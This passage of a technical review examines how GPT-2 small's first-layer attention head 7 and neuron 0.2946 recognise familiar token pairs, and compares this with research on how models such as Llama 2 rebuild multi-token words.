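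Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, instead started with the trained GPT-2 small and replaced each LayerNorm divisor with a constant. Replacing them all at once damaged the model irreparably, but replacing them gradually, with further training in between, worked. The first divisor replaced was the one before the first layer's MLP, which is the one that affects neuron 0.2946. The best version took about 500 million tokens of training and had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model with the same extra training that kept LayerNorm.

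Heimersheim concludes that freezing the divisor "probably does not obscure important model behaviour", but acknowledges that the original model doesn't work at all with constant divisors. The retrained model's success shows that a network can do without LayerNorm, but it is weaker evidence about how much the original network relies on it.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Without LayerNorm, the error in their test of head contributions fell from 49% to zero, as it must mathematically. Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident, and three neurons in the last layer that normally regulate its confidence stopped having any effect. The vector at the first position was no longer unusually long, and the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%.

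Removing LayerNorm also didn't improve attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one run into another. Baroni and colleagues suggest that other nonlinear parts of the model limit the method's accuracy. For neuron 0.2946, the softmax in head 7 and GELU would remain after LayerNorm was removed.

More recent methods remove normalization with less loss of performance or build the removal into training. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that starts training with ordinary normalization and gradually turns the normalization layers inside the model into fixed linear maps. The standard version keeps the final normalization because removing that too makes the model more fragile. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model of GPT-2's size that uses sparsemax,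 an alternative to softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention. Removing all 25 normalization layers raised the model's loss by only 0.0087.

One could repeat the ten-pair comparison for neuron 0.2946 in a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, where each contribution is exact. If head 7 still separated familiar from unfamiliar pairs, LayerNorm would probably not be essential to the effect. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the additional training could have changed what the neuron does. Both Heimersheim and Baroni and colleagues caution that findings in the altered models may not hold for the originals.

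### From contribution to causal effect

A head's large contribution to a neuron's input shows that the head's output points in a direction the neuron responds to, but not that the head changes what the model does. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested the link between contribution and behavior in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They studied next-token neurons, neurons in the last few layers whose output raises the probability of one particular token.

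The analysis of each neuron used the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, on which the neuron was most active. Each head's score on a prompt was the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, and a head counted as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. The score leaves out LayerNorm's divisor, but dividing all the scores by the same number wouldn't change which heads pass the test.

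Some heads were active only in particular phrases. One head in GPT-2 Large activated the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" had one head for rankings, as in "number one", and another for identification numbers, as in "passport number". To check such descriptions, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation for each head and use it to predict whether the head would be active on new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so most explanations were only slightly informative.

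Neo and colleagues also set individual heads' outputs to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. This probability fell more on prompts where the head had been active, in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The differences were statistically significant, with $p$-values from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-23}$, but the changes in probability were small. They suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads in later layers may take over when one is missing.

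The experiment supports a causal link between the heads and the predicted tokens. It is less direct evidence that the effect goes through the chosen neurons, because ablating a head also changes the input to every later component. Measuring the neurons' activations after the ablation would have shown whether the heads drive them.

This problem is much smaller in the first layer. All 12 heads compute their outputs from the embeddings in parallel, so removing head 7 doesn't change the other heads' outputs, and no backup head can compensate before the signal reaches the neuron. Only LayerNorm lies between the heads and the MLP neurons. Removing head 7 would therefore change neuron 0.2946's pre-activation by almost exactly the head's contribution, apart from the effect of the change in LayerNorm's divisor.

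The decomposition can't establish whether head 7's contribution is high on familiar pairs because its attention is focused. Neither version of the LessWrong post reports an intervention that tests this. A researcher could run the model on "hot cat" but force head 7 to put 96% of its attention on " hot". With the numbers from the worked example, the pre-activation would rise from −0.50 to 2.14 and the neuron would fire. If " cat" had a skip contribution of −2.0 instead of +0.8, the pre-activation would reach only −0.66 and the neuron would stay off, which would show that focused attention in head 7 isn't enough without a suitable second token. The reverse test would give head 7 the spread-out pattern on "hot dog". If the neuron still fired, attention couldn't be the main reason it responds to the pair.

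## Do these parts add up to a recognition mechanism?

The LessWrong post combines the skip contribution, head 7 and neuron 0.2946 into an algorithm for recognising a familiar pair. It consists of three checks at the second token:

- **Suffix check:** the current token often ends a familiar pair. This information comes from the skip contribution, including heads 1 and 5.
- **Match check:** the current token fits the token before it, so head 7 focuses its attention there instead of spreading it.
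- **Prefix check:** the previous token often begins a familiar pair, so its token contribution through head 7 is high.

For a prefix $a$ and a suffix $b$, the part of the neuron's pre-activation that does the recognising is approximately

$$z_{ab} \approx s_b + \alpha_a t_a + \sum_{j \ne a}\alpha_j t_j$$

Here $s_b$ is the skip contribution, $\alpha_a$ is head 7's attention on the prefix, and $t_a$ is the prefix's token contribution. The sum covers the other tokens that head 7 attends to.

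The match, prefix and suffix each contribute by degree, rather than as separate yes-or-no decisions. The match and the prefix multiply, so a good prefix contributes little if head 7 hardly attends to it. The suffix term is added, so a very good suffix can make up for a mediocre match.

Even after head 7 has found a match, the prefix check could help the neuron respond to expressions and names without responding to every frequent pair. In "the dog", for example, head 7 may attend strongly from " dog" to " the" because the two often occur together. If function words have negative token contributions, as the post suggests, attending to " the" would lower the neuron's activation.

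### Three test inputs

The worked example's invented numbers show how the checks interact. The skip contribution is +0.8, the bias is −1.5, and the token contribution is +3.0 for prefixes and −1.0 for everything else. To isolate the match, we assume that " cat" is as good a suffix as " dog".

| Input | Suffix check | Match check | Prefix check | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot dog" among ordinary words | passes | passes | passes | 2.14 |
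| "hot cat" among ordinary words | passes | fails | passes | −0.50 |
| "Air George Social real hot cat" | passes | fails | passes | 1.10 |

As in the worked example, "hot cat" fails because head 7 spreads its attention over tokens with negative contributions.

In the last input, every token before " cat" is a good prefix. Head 7 still spreads its attention, but 70% of it now lands on tokens that contribute +3.0, so the neuron turns on even though no two neighbouring tokens belong together. The post predicts that head 7 would cause the same error on any text made up only of prefixes, but doesn't report testing one. It argues that ordinary text contains enough function words and other non-prefixes to keep the average contribution low. A list of first names might come close to being all prefixes.

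The suffix check limits false alarms. If " cat" had a skip contribution of −2.0, the pre-activation in the last input would be −1.70 and the neuron would stay off. A text made up of prefixes should therefore cause false alarms mainly at tokens that are also plausible suffixes.

### Searching all 2.5 billion pairs

If the algorithm is right, the weights alone should be enough to identify familiar pairs. Both versions of the post test this on all 50,257² possible pairs.

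The earlier version starts with the match check, which leaves about 1 million pairs. In each pair, the prefix scores about 4.0 above average and higher than the suffix itself. The earlier version then assumes that head 7 attends only to the prefix, adds head 7's contribution to the skip contribution, and keeps the pairs whose total exceeds a threshold.

The author accepts this rough approximation because research on sparse autoencoders suggests a sharp boundary between known and unknown entities. That research only weakly supports using the approximation for a single neuron in GPT-2's first layer. Ferrando and colleagues studied larger models, and they discarded entities that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, which could make the boundary look sharper than it is.

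The later version uses attention in place of the raw score. It puts each pair into a fixed, generic text and requires head 7 to give the prefix a minimum share of its attention. It then estimates the contributions from head 7 and the skip connection and applies a second threshold. Both thresholds can be calibrated on a small set of known pairs. The search takes less than a second on one T4 GPU.

Attention is closer to what the neuron receives, but it depends on the generic text. Gibson uses a similar shortcut to search the first layer for neurons that respond to context. The method takes the softmax denominators of six broad heads from one "calibration text" and estimates how much each vocabulary token would contribute to each neuron. It ranks neurons by their 20th-largest contribution, ignoring the sign, and selects at least 100. Some of the selected neurons respond to properties that the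 calibration text doesn't have.

The shortcut is riskier for a local head like head 7, whose softmax denominator varies more with the surrounding words, so a different generic text could change which pairs pass. Repeating the search with several texts would show how much the results depend on the choice of text.

The search is fast because it does very little work per pair. Once the queries and keys are available, computing head 7's score for a pair takes 64 multiplications, whereas running one token through the whole first layer takes about 7 million. The search still checks every pair, so the author acknowledges that its time complexity is no better than brute force.

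### Real pairs and glitch pairs

The earlier version lists about 190 of the pairs it found, including " Wall Street", " Harry Potter" and " fossil fuels". The later one lists about 260, including " stock market", " Tim Cook" and " Industrial Revolution". Some entries are the beginnings of longer names, such as " Joe Rog" (Joe Rogan), " Alice Mun" (Alice Munro) and " Zach Gal" (Zach Galifianakis).

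Both lists also contain glitch pairs, which pass the checks but are not real expressions. Examples are " Capitol dioxide", " Serge balls", " Pope Anna" and " electrical flowers". One glitch pair, " Mountain Caller", is on both lists.

In the earlier version, the author writes that it "feels like" at least half of the pairs are real. A hand count of the first 50 pairs in each list, made for comparison and not taken from either version, gives the following result:

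| List | Real | Doubtful | Glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 35 | 1 | 14 |
| Later version | 22 | 3 | 25 |

The count treats a pair as real if it is an established expression or name, or part of one. Another reader would classify some pairs differently. The samples also aren't random. The earlier list is grouped by suffix, and the author chose the thresholds to produce lists short enough to print. So the difference between the lists doesn't show that the earlier procedure is better.

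Even the lower figure is far above chance. If 1 million of the 2.5 billion possible pairs were real expressions, 50 random pairs would contain 0.02 of them on average. The weights used in the search hold information about which tokens belong together.

Several of the apparent glitches are real expressions with the middle missing. The earlier list has " Call Duty" (*Call of Duty*), " Ghost Shell" (*Ghost in the Shell*) and " Madison Garden" (Madison Square Garden), and the later one has " Fall Boy" (Fall Out Boy) and " Philip Dick" (Philip K. Dick). Head 7 favours nearby tokens, not just the previous one. When " Duty" follows " Call of", attending two tokens back to " Call" could be useful. The token-token score doesn't depend on distance, so a search based on it would also match the two words when they are side by side.

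A pair on either list may also fail to activate the real neuron, because the search leaves out most of the other heads and approximates head 7's attention. Neither version reports running GPT-2 on the listed pairs and recording the activation of neuron 0.2946. That test would distinguish the model's mistakes from the search's.

### Why glitch pairs get through

The post blames glitch pairs partly on the low rank of head 7's query-key matrix, which makes some unrelated tokens match.

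Names are a common case. According to the earlier version, about five first names tend to pass with a famous person's surname. The list includes " Billy Graham", for example, but also " Anton Graham". First names have high token contributions because they begin so many familiar names, so " Billy" and " Anton" both pass the prefix check. Only the match check could distinguish them, but head 7 often confuses names.

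Training also does little to correct such mistakes. Most possible pairs never occur in the training text, so a wrong score for one of them never directly raises the loss. Training on other pairs might change the score, but nothing in training specifically lowers it.

The hand count fits this explanation. Eight of the 14 glitch pairs from the earlier list begin with a word fragment, such as " Syri" in " Syri Wars" or " Laur" in " Laur King", while none of the 35 real pairs do. The token after such a fragment normally continues the same word, so it seldom starts with a space. " Syri" would therefore rarely appear directly before " Wars" in the model's training data.

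Some prefixes also recur surprisingly often. " Serge" appears in nine pairs on the earlier list, with suffixes as different as " Johnson", " sheets" and " Bryant". A high token contribution could explain this, since a prefix's contribution is the same for every suffix. " Serge" might also attract head 7's attention more than most prefixes do.

Elhage and colleagues found a closely related mistake in one-layer models without MLPs. Such a model can learn that " keep" earlier in the text makes " mind" more likely after " in", as in "keep in mind", and " bay" more likely after " at", as in "keep at bay". If a single head does both, it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

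The reason is that the head stores each three-token rule in two separate parts:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

The first factor determines how much the current token $b$ attends to the earlier token $a$. The second determines how attending to $a$ changes the probability of the next token $c$. Whether " in" or " at" attends to " keep", the head copies the same information, so it makes both " mind" and " bay" more likely.

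Head 7's effect on neuron 0.2946 has the same form, with the neuron in place of the next token. The attention $\alpha_a$ depends on both tokens of the pair, but the token contribution $t_a$ depends only on the prefix. If head 7 mistakenly attends from " Graham" to " Anton", the token contribution is therefore the same as when " Anton" comes before its proper surname.

A single head that has learned both real phrases cannot avoid the "keep in bay" mistake, but any particular glitch pair can be avoided. " Orange County" and " Coast Guard" are both on the earlier list, and so is " Orange Guard", but " Coast County" is not. The match check therefore does not accept every good prefix with every good suffix.

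Elhage and colleagues suggest that the factored form probably helps the model overall despite these mistakes, because it lets the model store many useful rules. They leave open how much the mistakes reduce prediction accuracy and whether they persist in larger models. Glitch pairs may have little effect on accuracy if they almost never occur, even though they stand out in a search of every possible pair.

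### How many pairs can one head single out?

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) analyses how many relations between tokens a layer's queries and keys can store. In the simplest model, a list specifies which tokens are related, and the attention scores must pick out exactly those tokens in any context. The paper measures the resources available for this by the total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the width of each head.

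A lower bound follows from counting bits. Suppose there are $m$ tokens, $m'$ related pairs, and $b$ useful bits in each weight. The query and key matrices contain $2d_{\text{model}}D_K$ weights, so they can represent at most $2^{2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K}$ different lists. To be able to store any possible list, they need

$$2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K \gtrsim \log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$$

Head 7 has a width of 64 and reads vectors of 768 numbers, so its query and key matrices contain 98,304 weights. Applied to GPT-2's vocabulary, the bound gives:

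| Arbitrary pairs to store | Useful bits needed per weight |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 16 |
| 1 million | 130 |

Each weight normally has 32 bits, so head 7's matrices can't store an arbitrary list of a million pairs. The million pairs that pass the earlier version's match check must therefore come mostly from broader patterns, such as first names going with surnames, unless the token embeddings store much of the list. Training can adjust the embeddings too, but every other part of the model also depends on them.

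The bound assumes an arbitrary list of expressions and perfect accuracy. Real expressions have a lot of structure, so a head could store more of them than the table suggests, especially if some errors are acceptable. But the same structure makes glitch pairs more likely. A head that learns that " Billy" resembles other first names can represent many names using little of its capacity, but may then treat the wrong first name before " Graham" as familiar.

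Adler also tested how large the key dimension has to be in practice. Small attention layers learned lists in which every token had exactly one partner, with between 64 and 512 tokens in the main experiments. The smallest total key dimension that worked well was approximately

$$D_K \approx 1.19\,\frac{m\log m}{d_{\text{model}}}$$

With 768-number embeddings and a total key dimension of 64, this formula would allow about 4,900 tokens with one partner each, if the logarithm is natural. That is far fewer than GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The formula also applies only when the key dimension is divided into heads in the best way, and a single head often did much worse.

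Adler attributes the difference to interference. When there are far more tokens ($m$) than embedding dimensions ($d_{\text{model}}$), the embeddings overlap, so a head meant to respond to one token also responds weakly to many others. This noise grows with the number of tokens the head handles. In Adler's construction, a single head needs a key dimension that grows with $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$, while several heads that share the tokens need only $(m/d_{\text{model}})\log m$ in total. For GPT-2, $m/d_{\text{model}}$ is about 65. Adler notes that a different single-head design might do better.

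The advantage of several heads persisted in a more realistic experiment. Adler trained a one-layer transformer with GPT-2 small's frozen token embeddings on 6,144 common tokens, each with a randomly chosen partner. Given a token, the model had to recall its partner, find that partner among 16 pairs in the context, and output the other member of the pair.

With several heads and a total key dimension of 512, the model came close to perfect accuracy. With one head and a total key dimension of 256 or more, some runs collapsed to almost zero and the rest levelled off at about 81%. Too many heads could also hurt, as eight heads of width 8 did at a total key dimension of 64.

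Random partners are harder to store than real expressions, so these numbers don't measure head 7's true capacity. But the numbers suggest that the model would benefit from dividing familiar pairs among several heads. Heads 3 and 4 also attend locally and match some suffixes to the right prefixes, so a search that uses only head 7 may miss pairs that those heads handle. The later version, which focuses on one head and one neuron, may describe only part of the first layer's recognition.

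### Would a simpler method find the same pairs?

A commenter on the earlier version liked that the search extracts information without a dataset, but asked whether a method that doesn't look inside the model would work as well. One suggestion was to give the model a random first token, let it predict the second, and perhaps filter the results by the probability the model assigns them.

This would be easy to test. One run on a prefix gives the probabilities of all 50,257 possible suffixes, so 50,257 runs would cover every pair. That takes about 40 times as many multiplications as calculating all of head 7's scores, but it is still a small job.

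Raw probabilities would favour frequent pairs such as "of the". Dividing each suffix's probability by its average over all prefixes would largely correct for this by favouring suffixes that are unusually likely after a particular prefix. The probabilities also draw on all 12 layers, which could filter out many of the first layer's mistakes. This method might well produce a cleaner list than the search does.

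The author replies that another alternative is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations separating known from unknown entities, and then run the model on every pair. The author argues that the weight-based search mainly saves time. It also shows that the current and previous tokens are enough to compute most of the signal, which a researcher using a probe might not know in advance.

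The savings could be larger for longer sequences. There are about 127 trillion possible three-token sequences, too many to run individually. The author suggests that a search based on a known mechanism wouldn't have to try them all, because attention compares tokens two at a time. Neither version describes such a mechanism for three tokens, so these savings are still hypothetical.

The post's main purpose is to check the explanation of the neuron, so it doesn't matter much whether a simpler method gives a better list. The author argues that recovering familiar pairs not used to build the explanation is good evidence for it. This is reasonable, since a badly wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce " Planned Parenthood" and " Visual Studio" from a handful of examples.

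But the lists are weaker evidence for the neuron's role than for head 7's. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 7 matches " Einstein" to " Albert" without using neuron 0.2946. The earlier version reports that head 7's scores alone leave too many nonsense pairs and that adding the neuron makes the results much cleaner, but it gives no numbers. A researcher could repeat the search with randomly chosen first-layer neurons in place of 0.2946. If the lists were just as good, head 7 would be mostly responsible for their quality.

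A labelled test set, such as the common expressions and swapped pairs suggested earlier for neuron 0.2946, would make this comparison more reliable. It would also show how many familiar pairs the search misses, which can't be determined from a list of successes. The earlier version reports both missed pairs and false alarms but doesn't estimate how many.

Neither version of the post reports an ablation like those of Neo and colleagues. The recovered lists can't replace that kind of test because they depend only on the first layer's weights, so they would be the same even if no later layer used the output of neuron 0.2946.

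## Do other models recognise familiar sequences in the same way?

The account of GPT-2 small is based mainly on one head and one neuron. Most studies of larger models instead examine how a model rebuilds a word from its pieces. Busigin and Pinter give the most detailed explanation, based mainly on Llama 2 7B. In that model, attention brings information about the first token to the second, and the MLP combines the two. But changing how the heads divide their attention makes almost no difference, whereas in GPT-2 small that division seems to separate familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones.

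### Measuring whether a model has rebuilt a word

Busigin and Pinter split words that have a single token, such as " poor", and compare the result with the intact word. Their measure is canonicity, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and at the intact word:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos(r_{\text{split}},\, r_{\text{whole}})$$

They take both vectors from the second-to-last layer, because the last one reshapes the stream to predict the next token.

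Canonicity is closely related to the model's behaviour. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth. Different splits of the same word can have different canonicity. For example, " shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when split into " sh" and "own", but 0.29 when split into " show" and "n".

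Models generally still perform well when text is split into tokens in unfamiliar ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on randomly chosen tokenizations that never occurred in their training. Instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their original performance across 20 benchmarks.

### Copying activations between paired splits

To find out which parts of the model rebuild words, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that share a token. In some pairs, only the first token differs. For example, the model rebuilds "poor" well from " po" and "or" (canonicity 0.91), but rebuilds "error" badly from " err" and "or" (0.48). In other pairs, only the second token differs, as with " fo" and "lder" (0.94) and " fo" and "od" (0.51). They had more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

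They used activation patching. They ran the model on " err" and "or", replaced one component's output at "or" with its output from the "poor" run, and then ran the rest of the model. If the component carries the information the model uses, the final vector should move towards "poor".

When the first token differed, the failed splits had an average similarity of 0.44 to the other run's word. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) raised this to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful splits themselves. The copy therefore closed

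$$\frac{0.69-0.44}{0.91-0.44} \approx 53\%$$

of the gap, more than any other single component. Copying from layer 0 had no effect. The model's predictions changed too. Its top prediction matched that of the intact word in 27.6% of cases after the copy, up from 3.5%. Copying the same output from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

When the second token differed, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. This makes sense if attention mainly supplies information about the first token, which is the same in both runs, and the MLP combines that information with the second token.

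Most of the attention effect comes from three of the layer's 32 heads. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 close another 7% together. Copying all three at once closes 39%, so they work better in combination. The heads' outputs point only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Busigin and Pinter therefore describe the signal as a nudge that the MLP uses to build the word.

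Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, then fell at higher factors. They conclude that the MLP transforms its input continuously instead of looking up a stored entry.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the factor applies after the MLP's neurons have responded. Even if each neuron switched on abruptly, scaling the MLP's output smoothly would probably have a smooth effect on later layers. A better test for a gate would be to scale the signal from the three heads and check whether the MLP's output changes suddenly.

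### Does the division of attention matter?

According to *localising recognition*, head 7 in GPT-2 small concentrates its attention on the prefix when a pair is familiar. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter found that the first token's value vectors carry almost all of the signal. Copying queries, keys or attention patterns made a negligible difference.

One explanation is that the input was short. It consisted only of a start-of-text token and the two pieces of the word, so a head had few tokens to spread its attention over, and there were no function words to lower its output.

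The result also depends on what the test measures. Suppose a head gives " po" 90% of its attention in the "poor" run but gives " err" only 30% in the "error" run. Copying the attention pattern would triple the amount of " err" in the head's output without adding any " po". This can't turn "error" into "poor", so the test would find no effect even if the change in attention marked the two tokens as belonging together.

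Another comparison has a similar problem, because cosine similarity ignores length. When two splits share a first token, layer 1's attention outputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so the heads seem to write in nearly the same direction whether or not the model rebuilds the word. But a head that attended three times as strongly to the first token would write a longer vector in almost the same direction. Copying the output from the failed run into the successful one accounts for length, and this lowered the similarity to the intact word only from 0.94 to 0.92. The strength of attention therefore has little effect on rebuilding, but it could still matter for recognition.

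The pairs don't contrast familiar sequences with unfamiliar ones either, because both are rare. "Poor" and "error" are real words, but the tokenizer would normally give each a single token, so the model would hardly ever have seen " po" followed by "or". The closest comparison with ordinary pairs is the control described earlier, in which copying attention had about an eighth of the effect on sequences such as "the cat". That control didn't test fixed expressions separately. Repeating it with "hot dog" and "real dog" would show whether a familiar pair of whole words behaves more like a split word or like "the cat".

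Llama may nevertheless have something like a recognition signal. Busigin and Pinter took the average residual vector of the most successful splits, $\mu_s$, and that of the least successful, $\mu_f$, and defined the direction

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_s-\mu_f}{\lVert \mu_s-\mu_f\rVert}$$

At layer 2, a split's position along this direction predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would rebuild the word. The same direction reached 0.91 on new words placed in Wikipedia sentences. The test left out the middle 60% of splits, which made the two groups easier to separate. It also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Copying attention patterns between runs and measuring movement along $\hat d$ would give a fairer comparison with GPT-2 small than checking whether one word turned into another.

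### Telling words from nonwords

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Llama 2 7B, came closer to testing familiarity. It collected 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling their tokens, while keeping tokens that normally end a word, such as "ing", in last place. A simple classifier then labelled each sequence as a word or nonword, based on the labels of the four examples whose hidden states at the last token were most similar to its own.

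Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. The model might still recognise familiar sequences as early as GPT-2 small does, despite the low accuracy in the first layers. The classifier compared whole vectors, so it could easily miss a signal in one direction, such as the output of a single neuron.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens. Accuracy reached only 61%, which they take as evidence that the model recognises complete words and not just tokens that often occur together. However, the last token of a three-token nonword comes after two mismatched joins, and the middle token after only one, so accuracy should be lower at the middle token even if the model only tracks which tokens occur together.

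Their attention measurements offer some support for the GPT-2 account. In the first two or three layers, on ordinary Wikipedia text, the second token of a two-token word attended much more to the token before it than a single-token word did to the preceding word. In later layers, it attended less. The difference could still come from the second token alone, since a fragment such as "tarian" almost always continues a word. The study didn't compare the same fragment after a matching prefix and a mismatched one.

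Attention within a word also matters in newer models. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters. They counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five tokens whose input embeddings best matched the hidden state at some position. In Gemma 2 9B, they could recover at least 95% of the tokens at the best layer. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers substantially reduced recovery.

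But recovery doesn't fully explain how well models handle such input. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% of tokens and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered more tokens (70%) but lost 35.8 points.

### Looking up a word or building it

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that models store an inner lexicon in their MLP layers. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs at "ing" that resembled the embedding of the whole word. These appeared in only about 5% of layers. The researchers could read 85% of the words from the hidden state, but only 18% after removing these outputs. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

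The lexicon seems to be incomplete. For words that the tokenizer normally splits, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's hidden state into a prompt designed to make the model repeat the word. For about 23% of the words, no layer's hidden state led the model to repeat the word correctly.

Busigin and Pinter cite the smooth response to scaling as evidence against a discrete lookup, but their experiment doesn't settle the matter. Kaplan and colleagues' ablation doesn't settle it either, because removing an output that resembles the whole word would do damage whether the MLP retrieved that output from storage or computed it from the pieces.

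Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign that models join tokens. They trained linear probes to read the current and neighbouring tokens from hidden states in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for instance, information about both tokens would fade at " Wars", perhaps because the model replaces it with a representation of the films.

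Feucht and colleagues turned this into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token at position $t+i$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into " Cal", "g" and "ary". The full sequence should score higher than "g" and "ary" alone, because a drop in the probability of " Cal" lowers the shorter sequence's score.

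They used the score to extract a vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles, much as the search in GPT-2 small extracted familiar pairs from the model's weights. Of about 1,800 sequences extracted with Llama 2 7B, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, but they included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the extracted sequences were words or entities, although others were expressions such as "gold medalists".

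Feucht and colleagues studied only entities that the models knew, not fictional towns or the names of people who aren't famous, so it is unclear whether erasure depends on familiarity. A model might instead forget the separate tokens of any sequence that looks like a name.

### Why some models take more layers

Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models, though not on GPT-2 small. In every model, attention first carried information from the earlier token, and the MLPs then combined it with the later one. The number of layers this took varied widely.

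To measure it, they copied the entire residual stream at the last token after each layer, again using pairs with different first tokens. The table gives the share of the gap that copying closed after layer 1 and the first layer at which copying closed at least 80% of it.

| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% reached, two-token words | 80% reached, four-token words |
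|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 82.8% | layer 1 | layer 5 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 74.0% | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 62.2% | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 60.5% | layer 2 | layer 5 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 59.9% | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 26 | 51.9% | layer 2 | layer 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | layer 5 | layer 17 |
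| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 25.8% | layer 7 | layer 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 15.7% | layer 10 | layer 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 4.0% | layer 5 | layer 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 2.3% | layer 7 | layer 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 2.3% | layer 7 | layer 17 |

For two-token words, the six RoPE models reach 80% between layers 1 and 3, and the five models with learned absolute positions do so between layers 5 and 10. Position encoding separates the two groups, while size, training data and tokenizer do not. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were both trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and use GPT-2's tokenizer, but GPT-J, which uses RoPE, reaches 80% at layer 1, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned absolute positions, reaches it at layer 5.

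The comparison is observational, because the models differ in many other ways and the five with learned positions come from only three families. Training models that differ only in their position encoding would be a much stronger test.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with relative positions can identify the previous token immediately, whereas a model with learned positions must first compute which token that is. They didn't test this idea, and GPT-2 small doesn't fit it neatly. Heads 3, 4 and 7 in its first layer already attend to nearby tokens, and Kamoda and colleagues traced this to the weights. If learned positions delay joining in GPT-2 small, the reason can't simply be that no early head can find nearby tokens.

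The first two layers of GPT-2 Large may also do more with the pair than the 2.3% figure suggests. After the copy, the earlier position still holds " err", and later layers can read it again and undo the change. In the models with learned positions, the earlier token remained essential until somewhere between layers 5 and 8. The low figure shows only that the process is far from finished after layer 1.

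If GPT-2 small resembles the larger GPT-2 models, its first layer might recognise a pair well before the model has joined it, since recognition requires only a single number. How much later joining would finish is hard to estimate. GPT-2 Large reaches 80% at layer 7 of 36, which corresponds to about layer 2 in a 12-layer model if joining takes the same proportion of layers, or layer 7 if it takes the same number.

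### Longer words pass information along

Most names and expressions are not exactly two tokens long, so Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six pieces and paired words that differed only in the first piece, such as " ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and " part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". In Llama 2 7B, copying the stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. Going from two pieces to three therefore took about three more layers, but going from three to six took only one more.

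Distance from the differing token also matters. When only the middle piece of a three-piece word differed, the model reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

The middle pieces help pass information along. Since "ic" and "ipa" are the same in both words, the residual streams at those positions can differ only because of what they received from earlier tokens. Busigin and Pinter replaced the streams there in a successful run with those from a failed one and measured how much canonicity fell at the last piece. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step along the word.

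Replacing all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. For five-piece words, the combined drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately. This suggests that the positions are partly redundant, so replacing one has less effect when the others are intact.

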